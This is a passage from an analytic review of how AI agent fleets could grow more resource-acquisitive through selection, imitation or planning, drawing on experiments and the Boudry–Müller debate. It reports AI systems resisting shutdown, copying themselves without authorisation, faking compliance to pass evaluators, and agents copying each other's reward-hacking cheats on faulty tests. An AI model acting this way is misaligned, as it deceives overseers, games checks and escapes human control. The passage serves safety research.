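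In one experiment, a population of 100 such models started from a model that copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. Most copying errors were fatal. Every model had the same computing budget, and those that produced more working offspring took more places in the next generation. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies.

Two mutations accounted for most of the change. The first raised the computation needed to build one model from 15.6 to 18.5 trillion operations, but it spread because 12 of its carrier's 21 offspring were exact copies, compared with 2 of the ancestor's 24. Selection therefore briefly favoured heavier use of a resource as a by-product of better copying. The second mutation reduced the computation to 14.5 trillion operations and improved copying further. No model could enlarge its budget, so the mutations changed how the models used resources, not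 how much they could get.

Hintze then followed single lineages for longer, each carrying a different text. One carried 64 letters that control a player in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Selection acted only on the game score, which rose from 47.5% to perfect in 107 steps. Two others carried texts that had no effect on which offspring continued. The first of these texts was a set of 100 facts. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions about them correctly. The second was a short story, which lost its title and drifted steadily away from its original meaning.

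The amount of computation used followed the same pattern. In the lineage with the story, selection favored copying that took less computation, and the computation per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. In the lineage with the game, selection ignored computation, and a chance error at the second step doubled the amount used, from 11.5 to 23.1 trillion operations. Selection for computing power didn't cause that increase, and these models can't plan, so someone who saw only the increase would have been wrong to infer either. These are single lineages, though, and another run could have gone differently.

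In an earlier version of the population experiment, Hintze chose parents by how quickly they copied themselves, without checking whether the offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that skipped almost all of the necessary work took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Selection has no foresight, but a system that planned to leave descendants would have had a reason to avoid this outcome, if it understood the rule.

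Hintze also points out that a model that replicates by copying its weights exactly cannot evolve, because the copies don't differ. Selection can still favor some versions over others in a mixed population of such models, but only until one version is left. When Hintze let small models copy their weights with random changes instead, accuracy at the block game stalled at about 57 to 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, and twelve by chance evolved a way to switch off their own mutations and then stopped changing.

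Companies routinely copy weights exactly, so in a fleet built on one model, any new variation must come from something other than the weights. In the arithmetic market, it came only from the prompts.

### Agents that know how they are selected

The market study addresses a weakness in earlier work. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a giving game for ten generations. Each agent started with 10 units. In each round, agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give any number of its units to the other, which received twice that number. After twelve rounds, the six agents with the most units survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies, and joined the survivors in the next generation.

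This copying rule depends directly on resources held. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents gave more over the generations and ended up richer, because every gift doubles. GPT-4o agents gave less and less. Even with Claude, cooperation developed in only three of five runs, those in which the first generation happened to give at least half of its holdings on average.

Vallinder and Hughes told every agent that its goal was to finish with as many units as possible, and that the best-performing half would survive. The agents reasoned step by step about what would work before writing a strategy. A rise in wealth could therefore come from selection among strategies, deliberate improvement of them, or both, and the design can't separate these explanations.

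The experiment also had no neutral control, so mutation bias remains a possible explanation, as Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Some of the change therefore belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Choosing survivors at random would have shown how much of the change occurs without selection, but to rule out planning, the researchers would also have had to hide the rules from the agents.

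### Copying that depends on resources taken

Later experiments come closer to selection for acquisition. The closest is a simulation by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They instructed three language models to be either selfish or public-spirited in writing strategies for sharing a resource such as a forest, then turned each strategy into fixed computer code. A simulated population of 512 users ran these strategies. From time to time, a user compared earnings with another user and tended to adopt that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more.

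In each round of the forest game, each player takes either a modest share or double that. The forest grows back completely if everyone takes the modest share, but if everyone takes double in the first round, nothing is left for the remaining nineteen rounds.

In groups of 64, only 19% of users ended up with public-spirited strategies. Random changes of attitude were equally likely to go either way, so without selection the figure should settle near 50%. Selection therefore favoured strategies that take more, although the code was fixed and no model made any decisions while it spread. The total harvest was only 15% of the way from the worst possible result to the best, which shows that a population can become more acquisitive and still acquire less.

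In groups of 4, the public-spirited share was 56% and the harvest reached 91%. One reason is that a greedy player does more damage in a small group. Under the game's rules, one player who takes double from a full forest leaves it about 16% smaller for the next round in a group of 4, but less than 1% smaller in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point to selection between groups, since small groups are more likely to consist entirely of restrained players, who then earn more than the rest.

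This is good evidence that copying can spread acquisitive behaviour without anyone planning during the process. It is weaker evidence of where such behaviour comes from, because the researchers asked for the selfish strategies and a language model reasoned about how to be selfish before the copying began. An agent fleet might never contain such strategies, or might contain them because its agents plan.

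*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that restraint can do well in larger populations. Five models played a game in groups of six, where players pay into a shared fund to avert a disaster that may wipe out their savings. From the measured earnings, the researchers calculated which model would spread if users copied the higher earners. The model that paid in least would spread in a population of six, which is a single group. In a population of 30, a model that paid exactly its fair share would spread, provided the risk of disaster was moderate or high. This doesn't contradict the forest result, because Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups that share a resource, while Huynh and colleagues kept groups of six and enlarged the population. Within one group, whoever pays less always finishes ahead, but across many groups, a model's earnings also depend on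 whether its groups avoid the disaster.

Another design copies agents according to their wealth, though its purpose is to improve performance. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to work on a task, pay one another and collect rewards. Rich agents become parents of new ones, and bankrupt agents drop out. Qi and colleagues report better results on tasks such as financial research, but do not report whether the agents became more acquisitive. They did test whether access to tools, which is also a resource, helped an agent multiply. They added an agent with access to every tool to a population of specialists that each had one. The agent with every tool multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy, while some of the specialists grew to between five and eight copies. In this trial, the extra access gave no lasting advantage in copying. The study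 also switched off part of the economy to test that part's importance, but it had no neutral control in which agents were copied at random.

*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) kept a model's behaviour as training material for later versions only if it had gained real storage space. Later versions generally took more space than the first, although one of three lineages lost most of its gains. However, the instructions told the model to look for space, so it was pursuing a goal as well as undergoing selection. In some simulated worlds where agents forage and reproduce, the agents also know the stakes, which makes it harder to separate selection from planning. Agents in *TerraLingua* (2026), for example, know their own energy and lifespan.

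None of these experiments combines hidden rules and a neutral control with copying that depends on resources gained, but the arithmetic market could with modest changes. Agents could use a tool to request extra tokens that made no difference to their answers, and the experimenter could copy the agents that held the most. If holdings rose further than in neutral runs with the same turnover, selection would have increased acquisition among agents that had no way of knowing that holding more tokens led to being copied.

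## Sensitivity to copying rates and to deployers' choices

Selection can change a fleet only as fast as versions replace one another, so anyone who knows the copying rates can work out how quickly acquisition should spread. Suppose 5% of a company's agents are hungry versions that use 20 units of computing power a day, and the rest are thrifty versions that use 10. In each generation, the hungry versions leave 1.1 successors for every 1 that the thrifty versions leave. The odds of finding a hungry agent start at 1 to 19 and grow by a factor of 1.1 per generation. If $p_t$ is the hungry share after $t$ generations, then

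$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+t\ln 1.1$$

The left side is the log-odds of the share, which rises by ln 1.1, about 0.095, every generation. For the hungry versions to reach half the fleet, the odds must grow 19-fold, which takes ln 19 / ln 1.1, or about 31 generations. That is a month if the company copies agents daily, and more than two and a half years if it copies them monthly.

A planning agent, by contrast, can request a larger quota as soon as it works out that one would help, no matter how often the company copies its agents.

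### The shape of the curve

The hungry share grows slowly at first. It reaches 12% after 10 generations, 26% after 20, 50% after 31 and 95% after 62. In the first ten generations, the fleet's average use rises only from 10.5 to 11.2 units, which an investigator could easily miss. The log-odds of the hungry share rise in a straight line from the start, so they are better to plot.

The time a version that gathers more resources takes to make up half the population depends heavily on its starting share and its copying advantage. With a 10% advantage, a version that starts as one agent in a thousand takes about 72 generations. If the advantage is only 1%, growing from 5% to half takes about 296 generations.

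The hungry versions also spread more slowly if their advantage varies between generations. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) study a model in which shocks sometimes hit every copy of a version at once. They prove that, over many generations, the log of the ratio of two types' numbers changes at a rate equal to the difference between their average log growth rates. Suppose the hungry versions leave 1.5 times as many successors as the thrifty ones in half of all generations, and 0.7 times as many in the other half. Their advantage still averages 1.1, but one good and one bad generation together multiply the odds by only 1.05. The hungry versions then take about 121 generations to grow from 5% of the population to half.

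Selection can be even slower when the competing types differ only slightly. In three of Lo and Zhao's simulated populations, the median time to get close to the behaviour selection favours ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations. If copying happens daily, that is about twenty months to six years.

Real fleets won't follow the curve exactly. If a company replaces the language model under all its agents at once, resource use can jump without selection or planning. Average use can also rise faster than the copying rates alone would allow if an agent finds a way to get more computing power and its successors inherit its notes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion to Lo and Zhao's paper, examines how this kind of inheritance changes the speed of adaptation. A rise faster than the predicted curve must therefore have some cause besides selection among existing versions, but that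 cause could be a model replacement or inherited learning rather than planning.

### Changing who gets copied

Changing how agents are copied is a stronger test than watching resource use over time. Suppose a company copies its agents monthly, the versions that use more resources now make up half the fleet, and average use is 15 units. The company could randomly divide the fleet into five groups, leave one alone, and change the copying in the other four.

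| Change | If selection caused the rise | If planning caused the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Stop copying and retiring agents | Average use stays at 15 | Agents keep increasing their own use |
| Choose by lottery which agents to copy | Average use drifts, with no trend | Agents keep increasing their own use |
| Copy thrifty versions 1.1 times as often as hungry ones | Average use starts to fall, and the hungry share is back to 5% after 31 generations | No fall due to planning unless agents learn of the new rule and want to be copied, in which case use can fall within one run |
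| Copy daily instead of monthly | The same curve, about 30 times faster by the calendar | The same speed by the calendar, or slower if each new copy starts with nothing |

The first change must cover retirement as well as cloning, because selection continues if the company still retires the worst-performing agents. The lottery is a neutral control, so a rise that persists under it could also come from mutation bias. In the last row, faster copying also increases rewriting, so mutation bias would act faster in calendar time.

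The company has to wait longer for a clear result if its fleet is small. Five generations after it starts favouring thrifty versions, average use should have fallen by about 1.2 units. With 100 agents, chance alone typically moves the average by about 1.1 units in that time, so the fall would be very weak evidence. With 2,000 agents and a separate decision about each copy, chance typically moves it by about 0.25 units, so a fall of 1.2 would stand out.

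The third change is most informative if the company separates the copying rule from what the agents know about it. In some groups, it would copy the thrifty versions more often without telling the agents. In others, it would announce that it now favours thrift but go on copying as before. Selection depends on the actual rule, while planning depends on what the agents believe the rule is. The two arithmetic markets tested only an unannounced rule, since accuracy moved in opposite directions although no agent knew the rules. Announcing a rule has the weakness that an agent may treat the announcement as an instruction and cut its use out of obedience rather than to get copied.

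### Users who imitate successful users

A company can set a copying rule by decree, but in a market the rule comes from many deployers watching one another. The 512-user simulation by Willis and colleagues works this way. In every generation, each user *i* adopted the language model and attitude (selfish or public-spirited) of a randomly chosen user *j* with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_j-\pi_i)}}$$

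Here $\pi$ is a user's earnings on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how much earnings affect imitation. Willis and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, which makes imitation fairly indiscriminate. A user switches half the time when the other user earned the same, and only 73% of the time when the other user earned 1 and they earned 0. If one type earns 0.1 more than another, its log-odds rise by about 0.05 per generation, so it needs about 59 generations to go from 5% to 50%.

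Heredity was also imperfect. Users who switched copied the model and the attitude but not the strategy, which was drawn anew from the 512 that the model had written under that attitude. An unusually profitable strategy could therefore make its type spread only a little.

Even this weak selection had large effects over 2,000 generations. Large groups led to greedy outcomes in two other games as well as the forest game. In one, players could keep their money or put it into a fund that doubled it and paid everyone an equal share. Public-spirited users ended at 40% of the population with groups of 4, and at 11% with groups of 64. In the other, at least half of each group had to pay to prevent a disaster, and public-spirited users ended at 18% with groups of 4 and 9% with groups of 64.

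Which model spread most also depended on the game. GPT-5.4 Mini ended up with 87% of users in the disaster game with groups of 64, but only 8% in the forest game with groups of 4, where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had 84%. Someone who saw only the disaster game might wrongly conclude that GPT-5.4 Mini spreads well in general.

The assistants' code was fixed, so apart from reactions already written into it, such as a response to a shrinking forest, a change in the rules could alter the population only through later imitation. Change through imitation is slow, as we would expect under selection.

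Willis and colleagues also varied the strength of selection, $\beta$, and found that the results were sensitive to it, although large groups still had the greater risk of a bad outcome. Setting $\beta$ to zero would make the simulation a neutral control, because every user would then switch half the time regardless of earnings.

The result is best read as evidence about the direction of change that imitation causes. Willis and colleagues say their study doesn't predict how fast that change would happen in a real market. If users reconsidered their assistant once a month, 2,000 generations would take 167 years. Real users also have switching costs and loyalties, which the simulation omits and which would presumably slow imitation further.

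### Responses that need no generations

Systems that plan also respond to what deployers want, so the two mechanisms are easy to confuse. If a company starts rewarding low computing use and use then falls, the company's choice could have worked through either selection or planning. Two facts help distinguish them: how long the fall took, and whether the same agents changed or other agents replaced them.

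Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, shows how large an immediate response can be. The experiment used 76 written scenarios designed to elicit behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying or gaining extra access privileges. Hoscilowicz ended each prompt with one of two short suffixes. One told the model to prioritise finishing its objective and keep control of the resources it needed. The other required transparency and compliance with human overrides, and forbade behaviour such as deception, replication and resisting shutdown. A second language model judged whether each response proposed or endorsed any of the behaviours the scenarios were designed to elicit.

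The 30-billion-parameter Instruct version of Qwen3 did so in 81.69% of its responses with the first suffix and 2.82% with the second. The two conditions used the same weights, and no copying took place between them. Changing the suffix had less effect on versions without instruction training. The rate for the 30-billion-parameter one fell from 60% to 25%, presumably because it follows instructions less reliably.

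A fleet built on the Instruct model could move from the lower rate toward the higher one in two ways. Suppose 5% of its agents carry the first suffix and 95% carry the second, so that about 7% of all responses are acquisitive or evasive. If agents with the first suffix leave 1.1 times as many successors as the others, that share reaches 42% after 31 generations. If the deployer instead adds the first suffix to every agent, it reaches 82% the next time the agents run. Each agent behaves as its parent did when the change comes from copying, whereas the deployer's edit changes the behavior of every agent that had the second suffix.

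An immediate change rules out selection between agents as its cause, but it doesn't show that the model was planning. The first suffix is a request for control over resources, so a model could produce such answers by following instructions. Hoscilowicz declines to infer any intent from them. The study also gives no rate for prompts without a suffix, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from encouragement and how much from prohibition. The scenarios are text, so the model never gained any resources. The experiment measures how quickly a deployer's words can change what a model proposes, and it wasn't designed to find out why a model would seek resources.

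Learning is slower than following an instruction but can be much faster than selection. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares agents that give fixed weights to finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct with agents that adjust this trade-off through experience. An agent that adjusts could become more acquisitive after a few dozen tasks in which extra computing power helped. The rise would be gradual and occur within a single agent, but an observer who looked only at the fleet's average might mistake it for selection. Unlike selection, it would follow the number of tasks each agent had done and would continue if copying stopped.

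### Are AI systems domesticated?

The tests above require someone to control the copying. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that people do control it, and that this undermines Hendrycks's prediction that selection will make AI selfish. They accept that AI populations can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but note that dogs meet them too, and that breeders produced obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing.

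Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich say AI systems meet that standard, because people decide which ones to develop, release and drop. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since some breeders want fighting dogs and an army may want lethal machines, but the result depends on what the breeders want. Competition between firms need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became safer, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the same side, arguing that people select AI systems for usefulness, which favours flattery over dominance.

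This is a good argument against expecting a drive for dominance by default. It is weaker against expecting ordinary resource acquisition, because breeders also produce traits they didn't intend. Darwin called one form of this "unconscious selection", as Boudry and Friederich themselves mention. A deployer who copies agents for their good code can unintentionally select for agents that acquire resources, even with full control over the copying.

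The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone choosing the criteria. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, an artificial-life simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

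Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think people who breed AI could lose control of it. In passages that Boudry quotes and disputes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they argue that anyone can copy and modify a model with downloadable weights, so many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. One firm may select for docility, and a later platform may then select for engagement or for getting past filters. They add that people also breed AI for greater cognitive ability, which narrows the gap in ability that lets people control it, and that imperfect containment favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers want AI reproduction to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete".

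Boudry replies that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers with different tastes produced the medieval crop varieties, and a diversity of tastes makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one type. If someone breeds an AI system to attack computers, the harm comes from that person's bad intentions.

### Boudry's test and the reply to it

Boudry also proposes a test for Darwinian accounts of deception. For such an account to be right, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness would have to be heritable and help agents get copied. Boudry and Friederich add in their joint paper that designers would have to fail throughout to select effectively against the trait. The same test works for resource acquisition, and it is fair because lineage records could show whether each condition holds.

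It is less clear how many generations the test requires. Boudry writes that a desire for dominance would need either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be true of a complex drive built up from small changes. But an existing variant with a 10% copying advantage can go from one agent in a thousand to half the population in 72 generations, and adding Hoscilowicz's short suffix to a prompt can produce a variant that at least proposes to gather resources. The copying advantage is a harder condition to meet, and no one in this dispute presents evidence that more acquisitive versions of deployed systems leave more successors.

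Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) object in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They argue that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or emerged from training, and that this leverage might eventually help the system replicate with heritable variation. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They concede that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but say it opens a path to the ecosystem scenario.

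Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also argues that how well a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future propagation. That claim seems too strong. If a deployer copies the agents with the best test scores, an agent that scores well through deception will leave more successors.

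Lo and Zhao's model shows when this would happen. Self-directed systems use all their resources to replicate, while compliant ones give up 10% of their growth to serve people. A third type, the impostors, are self-directed but give up 15% of their growth to look compliant. Evaluators penalise systems they judge to be self-directed, and they misjudge one compliant system in ten. If a penalty removes 30% of a system's successors, the compliant type grows fastest. If it removes 90%, wrongful penalties slow the compliant type so much that the impostors grow faster. Their advantage is then just under 4% per generation, enough to take them from 5% to half of a population of these two types in about 79 generations. This outcome would pass Boudry's test even though people controlled all the copying. These numbers are illustrative, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions,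 not forecasts.

The model also predicts that selection would change systems' behaviour gradually after human control ended. In three simulated cases, systems devoted an average of at least 87% of their activity to serving people during the first 50 generations after restrictions ended, although selection would eventually reduce this share to between 20% and 48%. Systems that had complied only as part of a plan could instead change their behaviour as soon as they learned that the restrictions were gone.

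Boudry and Friederich's view would gain support if lineages that gather resources shrank over successive generations once deployers stopped rewarding that behaviour. It would also gain support if fleets whose deployers had different preferences developed in different directions, and if nearly every copy could be traced through records to a human decision.

Müller and colleagues' position would gain support if acquisitive versions spread for many generations even as deployers tried to select against them, or if fleets under very different deployers all became more acquisitive. The clearest sign of an ecosystem would be a growing share of successors that no person had ordered. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot apply the distinction without measurable thresholds.

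A system might make one unauthorised copy of itself as part of a plan, or because something in its prompt suggested it, so a single copy would not be enough to tell selection from planning. Selection would become a plausible explanation if that copy produced further copies, these differed from one another, and the ones most inclined to copy themselves produced the most copies.

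## How a trait is distributed across related and unrelated systems

If nobody recorded how resource use rose, an investigator can still learn something by looking at which systems gather resources. If they all descend from one ancestor, they probably inherited the trait. If the trait appears separately in unrelated systems of similar ability, a shared cause is more likely. One possible cause is that each system worked out that resources are useful.

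### A tree of eight agents

Suppose a company runs eight agents built from two unrelated language models, A and B. Engineers made two versions of each model, then two agents from each version. Agents A1 and A2 come from one version of A, and A3 and A4 from the other. B1 to B4 follow the same pattern. Four of the eight agents use 20 units of computing power a day, and the other four use 10.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
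|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Scattered | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

A single event can explain the clustered case, because model A already used a lot of computing power and its four descendants inherited this trait. In the scattered case, the two agents in each pair differ, so at least one of them must differ from the version it came from, which takes at least four separate changes across the pairs.

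There are 70 ways to choose four hungry agents out of eight. Only 2 of them put all four in one family, so the clustered pattern would appear by chance about 3% of the time. But 16 put one hungry agent in each pair, so the scattered pattern would appear by chance about 23% of the time and is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence if A1, A3, B1 and B3 are also the four best agents on a coding test. Only 1 of the 70 ways selects exactly those four, so something connected with ability probably raised their use of computing power. Perhaps only the better agents could work out that computing power helps, or perhaps staff gave the best coders the longest tasks.

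In the scattered case, we also can't tell whether four agents gained the trait or four lost it. Biologists can rarely examine the ancestor, but a company that kept old versions of its agents can run them again and measure how many resources they use.

Selection requires unequal copying as well as inheritance. In the clustered case, A and B have four descendants each, so nothing suggests that resource-hungry versions left more successors. If A had six and B had two, selection for resource use would be possible, but so would selection for anything else that distinguishes A from B, because the tree contains only one comparison between a resource-hungry family and a thrifty one. The same caution applies to the instrumental behaviour that was concentrated in two Gemini models in one set of tests, because two models from one developer aren't independent cases. Better evidence would be a tree in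 which the trait arose in many separate branches, and those branches usually left more descendants than closely related branches without it.

Inheritance doesn't rule out planning either. Model A's descendants could have inherited a tendency to make acquisitive plans.

### Why unrelated models resemble each other

A trait scattered across several systems supports planning only if those systems are unrelated, and language models from different companies learn from much of the same human writing. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, cites a companion study of 568 forecasting questions in which the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.77. The models over- and underestimated much the same topics as human forecasters had before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that they absorbed human biases from their training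 data. They could absorb a habit of stocking up on resources in the same way, without planning to.

Developers also arrive at the same methods independently. Spiro lists 14 design features that were each invented three to five times by different research groups. One is attention, the mechanism that lets a model weigh some parts of its input more than others. These are features of a model's design rather than its behaviour, but they show that a trait can arise repeatedly without shared descent, and through planning by engineers rather than by the models.

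Models also learn from each other's outputs, which family trees often leave out. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the market for open models, counts a model as derived from another only if it takes over the other's weights, so a model trained on another's text counts as unrelated. Yet Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that a trait can pass between models this way even when researchers filter the training text to remove every trace of it. They gave the trait to three copies of one small model, then trained a chain of ten successors from each copy, with each successor learning from the previous model's outputs. The original copies showed the trait in every response, but the rate fell to 55.6% after one step and to 21.1% by the tenth. All the chains started from the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how well a trait would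 pass between models from different companies.

Parallel selection is harder to rule out. If two firms each keep the agents that write the best code, and extra computing power improves code, both firms will end up keeping agents that acquire more of it. Those agents will also have the highest coding scores, because the firms selected for coding performance. The trait will then appear in unrelated systems and match ability, as it would if it came from planning. The firms' records can separate the two explanations, because only selection requires versions that acquire less computing power to disappear over several generations.

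A trait may correlate clearly with ability across unrelated models without any planning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Larger models tended to misbehave more severely (a correlation of 0.67), and only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed emergent misalignment consistently. The researchers caused this trait by training every model on the same kind of data. Larger models were more susceptible to it, but this is not evidence that they had worked out a reason to misbehave.

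### What real family trees show

The largest known family trees of AI models come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many developers take an existing model, train it further for some purpose (fine-tuning), and upload the result with a link to its parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models and used these links to build the trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, although only two of its eighteen children had children of their own. The deepest trees reach nearly 40 generations.

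Laufer and colleagues mainly compared metadata, the labels that record things like a model's licence, languages and task. Models from the same family shared more labels than random pairs did. The licence stayed the same in 85% of 320,065 recorded inheritances, and the task in 77%.

In the model families on Hugging Face, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random changes can't easily explain. Suppose a parent has 100 labels and each child changes 10 of them at random. Each child shares 90 labels with the parent, but two siblings share only about 81. If both children make the same 10 changes instead, each still shares 90 labels with the parent, but the siblings share all 100. The Hugging Face families look more like the second case, so the changes have a direction.

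Licences tended to change from restrictive or commercial to permissive or "copyleft", which requires anyone who modifies the work to share it on the same terms. Some of these changes may have broken the terms of the parent's licence. Models that supported many languages tended to have descendants that listed only English. Model cards, the documents that describe models, were about half as long for child models as for their parents. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences from typical ancestor to typical descendant, and this order fits 84% of all licence changes. A similar order for tasks fits 95%.

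Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures and developers' habits cause these trends. In the Price equation, however, the trends belong to the transmission term, because they show how developers tend to modify models, not that models with permissive licences leave more descendants. Model cards are a good example of mutation bias. About 30% of derived models have cards with wording such as "automatically generated", probably because fine-tuning software writes the card.

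A later study of the same data, *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026), found that the ability to handle images together with text clusters closely by descent. The study identified this ability from each model's task label. Of 1,063 fine-tuned models with the ability, 94.5% had a parent that also had it. Of the 22,928 models fine-tuned from text-only parents, only 50 (0.218%) gained it. A few founders account for much of the growth. One model was the parent in 28% of the links between two image-text models, and the top three accounted for 49%.

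However, about 60% of image-text models on the site have no recorded parent. Some may have been trained from scratch, but Cebrian notes that many such models reuse a text model as a component, so a model with no recorded parent may still descend from another model. Laufer and colleagues face a similar problem when a developer releases a model in several sizes. They count the 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 as the starting points of separate families, though both came from the same developer.

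No one appears to have measured acquisitive behaviour across such a tree. Neither Laufer and colleagues nor Cebrian ran the models. Because anyone can download the weights, a researcher should be able to give several hundred models the same task with an option to request extra computing power, then compare the requests of siblings, cousins and unrelated models of the same size. The results would reveal little about differences between agents built on one model, though, because the trees don't track prompts, memories or tools, and a thousand agents with the same weights would appear as a single entry.

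### Filling in missing parents

Hugging Face held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), which is too many for anyone to trace the missing parents by hand. Researchers have developed two kinds of automatic method, one of which compares what models write. *PhyloLM* (2024) treats a model's choice of the next word or word fragment like a variant of a gene, and its trees recover known model families. *LLM DNA* (2025) also builds a tree from models' behaviour and generally gets the order of development right without using release dates. But such methods can be much less accurate. For 18 image generators with a documented history, *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.46 between the distances it measured and those on the true tree.

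The other kind of method compares the models' weights, as *Spanner* does. This is better for studying resource acquisition, because a tree built from behaviour makes the argument circular. If two unrelated models behave alike because both plan, a behaviour-based tree may place them close together, and their shared behaviour will then look inherited.

### Behaviour that spreads without copying

A family tree can also mislead when behaviour passes between existing agents. In the tree of eight, A1, A3, B1 and B3 might be the four agents that read the same chat channel. One may have found that extra computing power helped and told the other three, who followed its example.

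This horizontal spread can produce almost the same curve as selection. Suppose 5% of a fleet uses 20 units and the rest use 10. In each round, every agent observes one other agent chosen at random, and a 10-unit agent that observes a 20-unit agent adopts its habit 10% of the time. If the hungry share is $p$, the share in the next round is

$$p' = p + 0.1\,p\,(1-p)$$

The habit reaches half the fleet after about 30 rounds, close to the 31 generations that hungry versions needed with a 10% copying advantage. We therefore can't use the shape of the curve to distinguish imitation from selection. The elapsed time might help, because a round of imitation could last a minute and a generation a month.

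Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how strong imitation can be. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents were told not to cheat, but each programming problem had one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

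Some of that gap could come from the problems themselves, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates too. So Vaid also planted cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

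Vaid then built twelve networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the cheating rate on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

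No system in these experiments was a copy of a better-performing one, and the weights never changed. Someone who saw only the rising share of agents that cheated could easily have mistaken it for selection. However, Vaid studied cheating rather than resource acquisition, and agents might be less likely to imitate another agent that asks for a bigger quota.

### Ideas that become better at spreading

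Selection can still act on the ideas that pass between agents. In *Mind Viruses* (August 2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied texts that lead an agent to adopt a belief or carry out an action and then pass the text on. In one setting, agents met in pairs and afterwards remembered nothing of the conversation except what they had saved in files. The agents that had taken up the idea then met new agents.

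The researchers followed four of these ideas through 20 successive meetings, and all four survived. For two of the ideas, some of the altered versions at the end spread better than the original when each version was tested in 50 meetings. For the other two, most surviving copies were identical to the original.

This could be selection if an investigator treats the texts, rather than the agents, as the population. The improvement might also come from rewriting. Agents sometimes edited a text before saving it, and a language model may tend to make text more persuasive whether or not persuasive versions spread further. Papadopoulos and colleagues report no neutral control that would separate selection from this mutation bias.

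In other trials, the original belief faded over ten meetings while the text kept spreading just as well. A habit of gathering resources could fade in the same way unless it helped the text spread. Some models also resisted the ideas, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped them almost completely.

### Apparent contagion outside the laboratory

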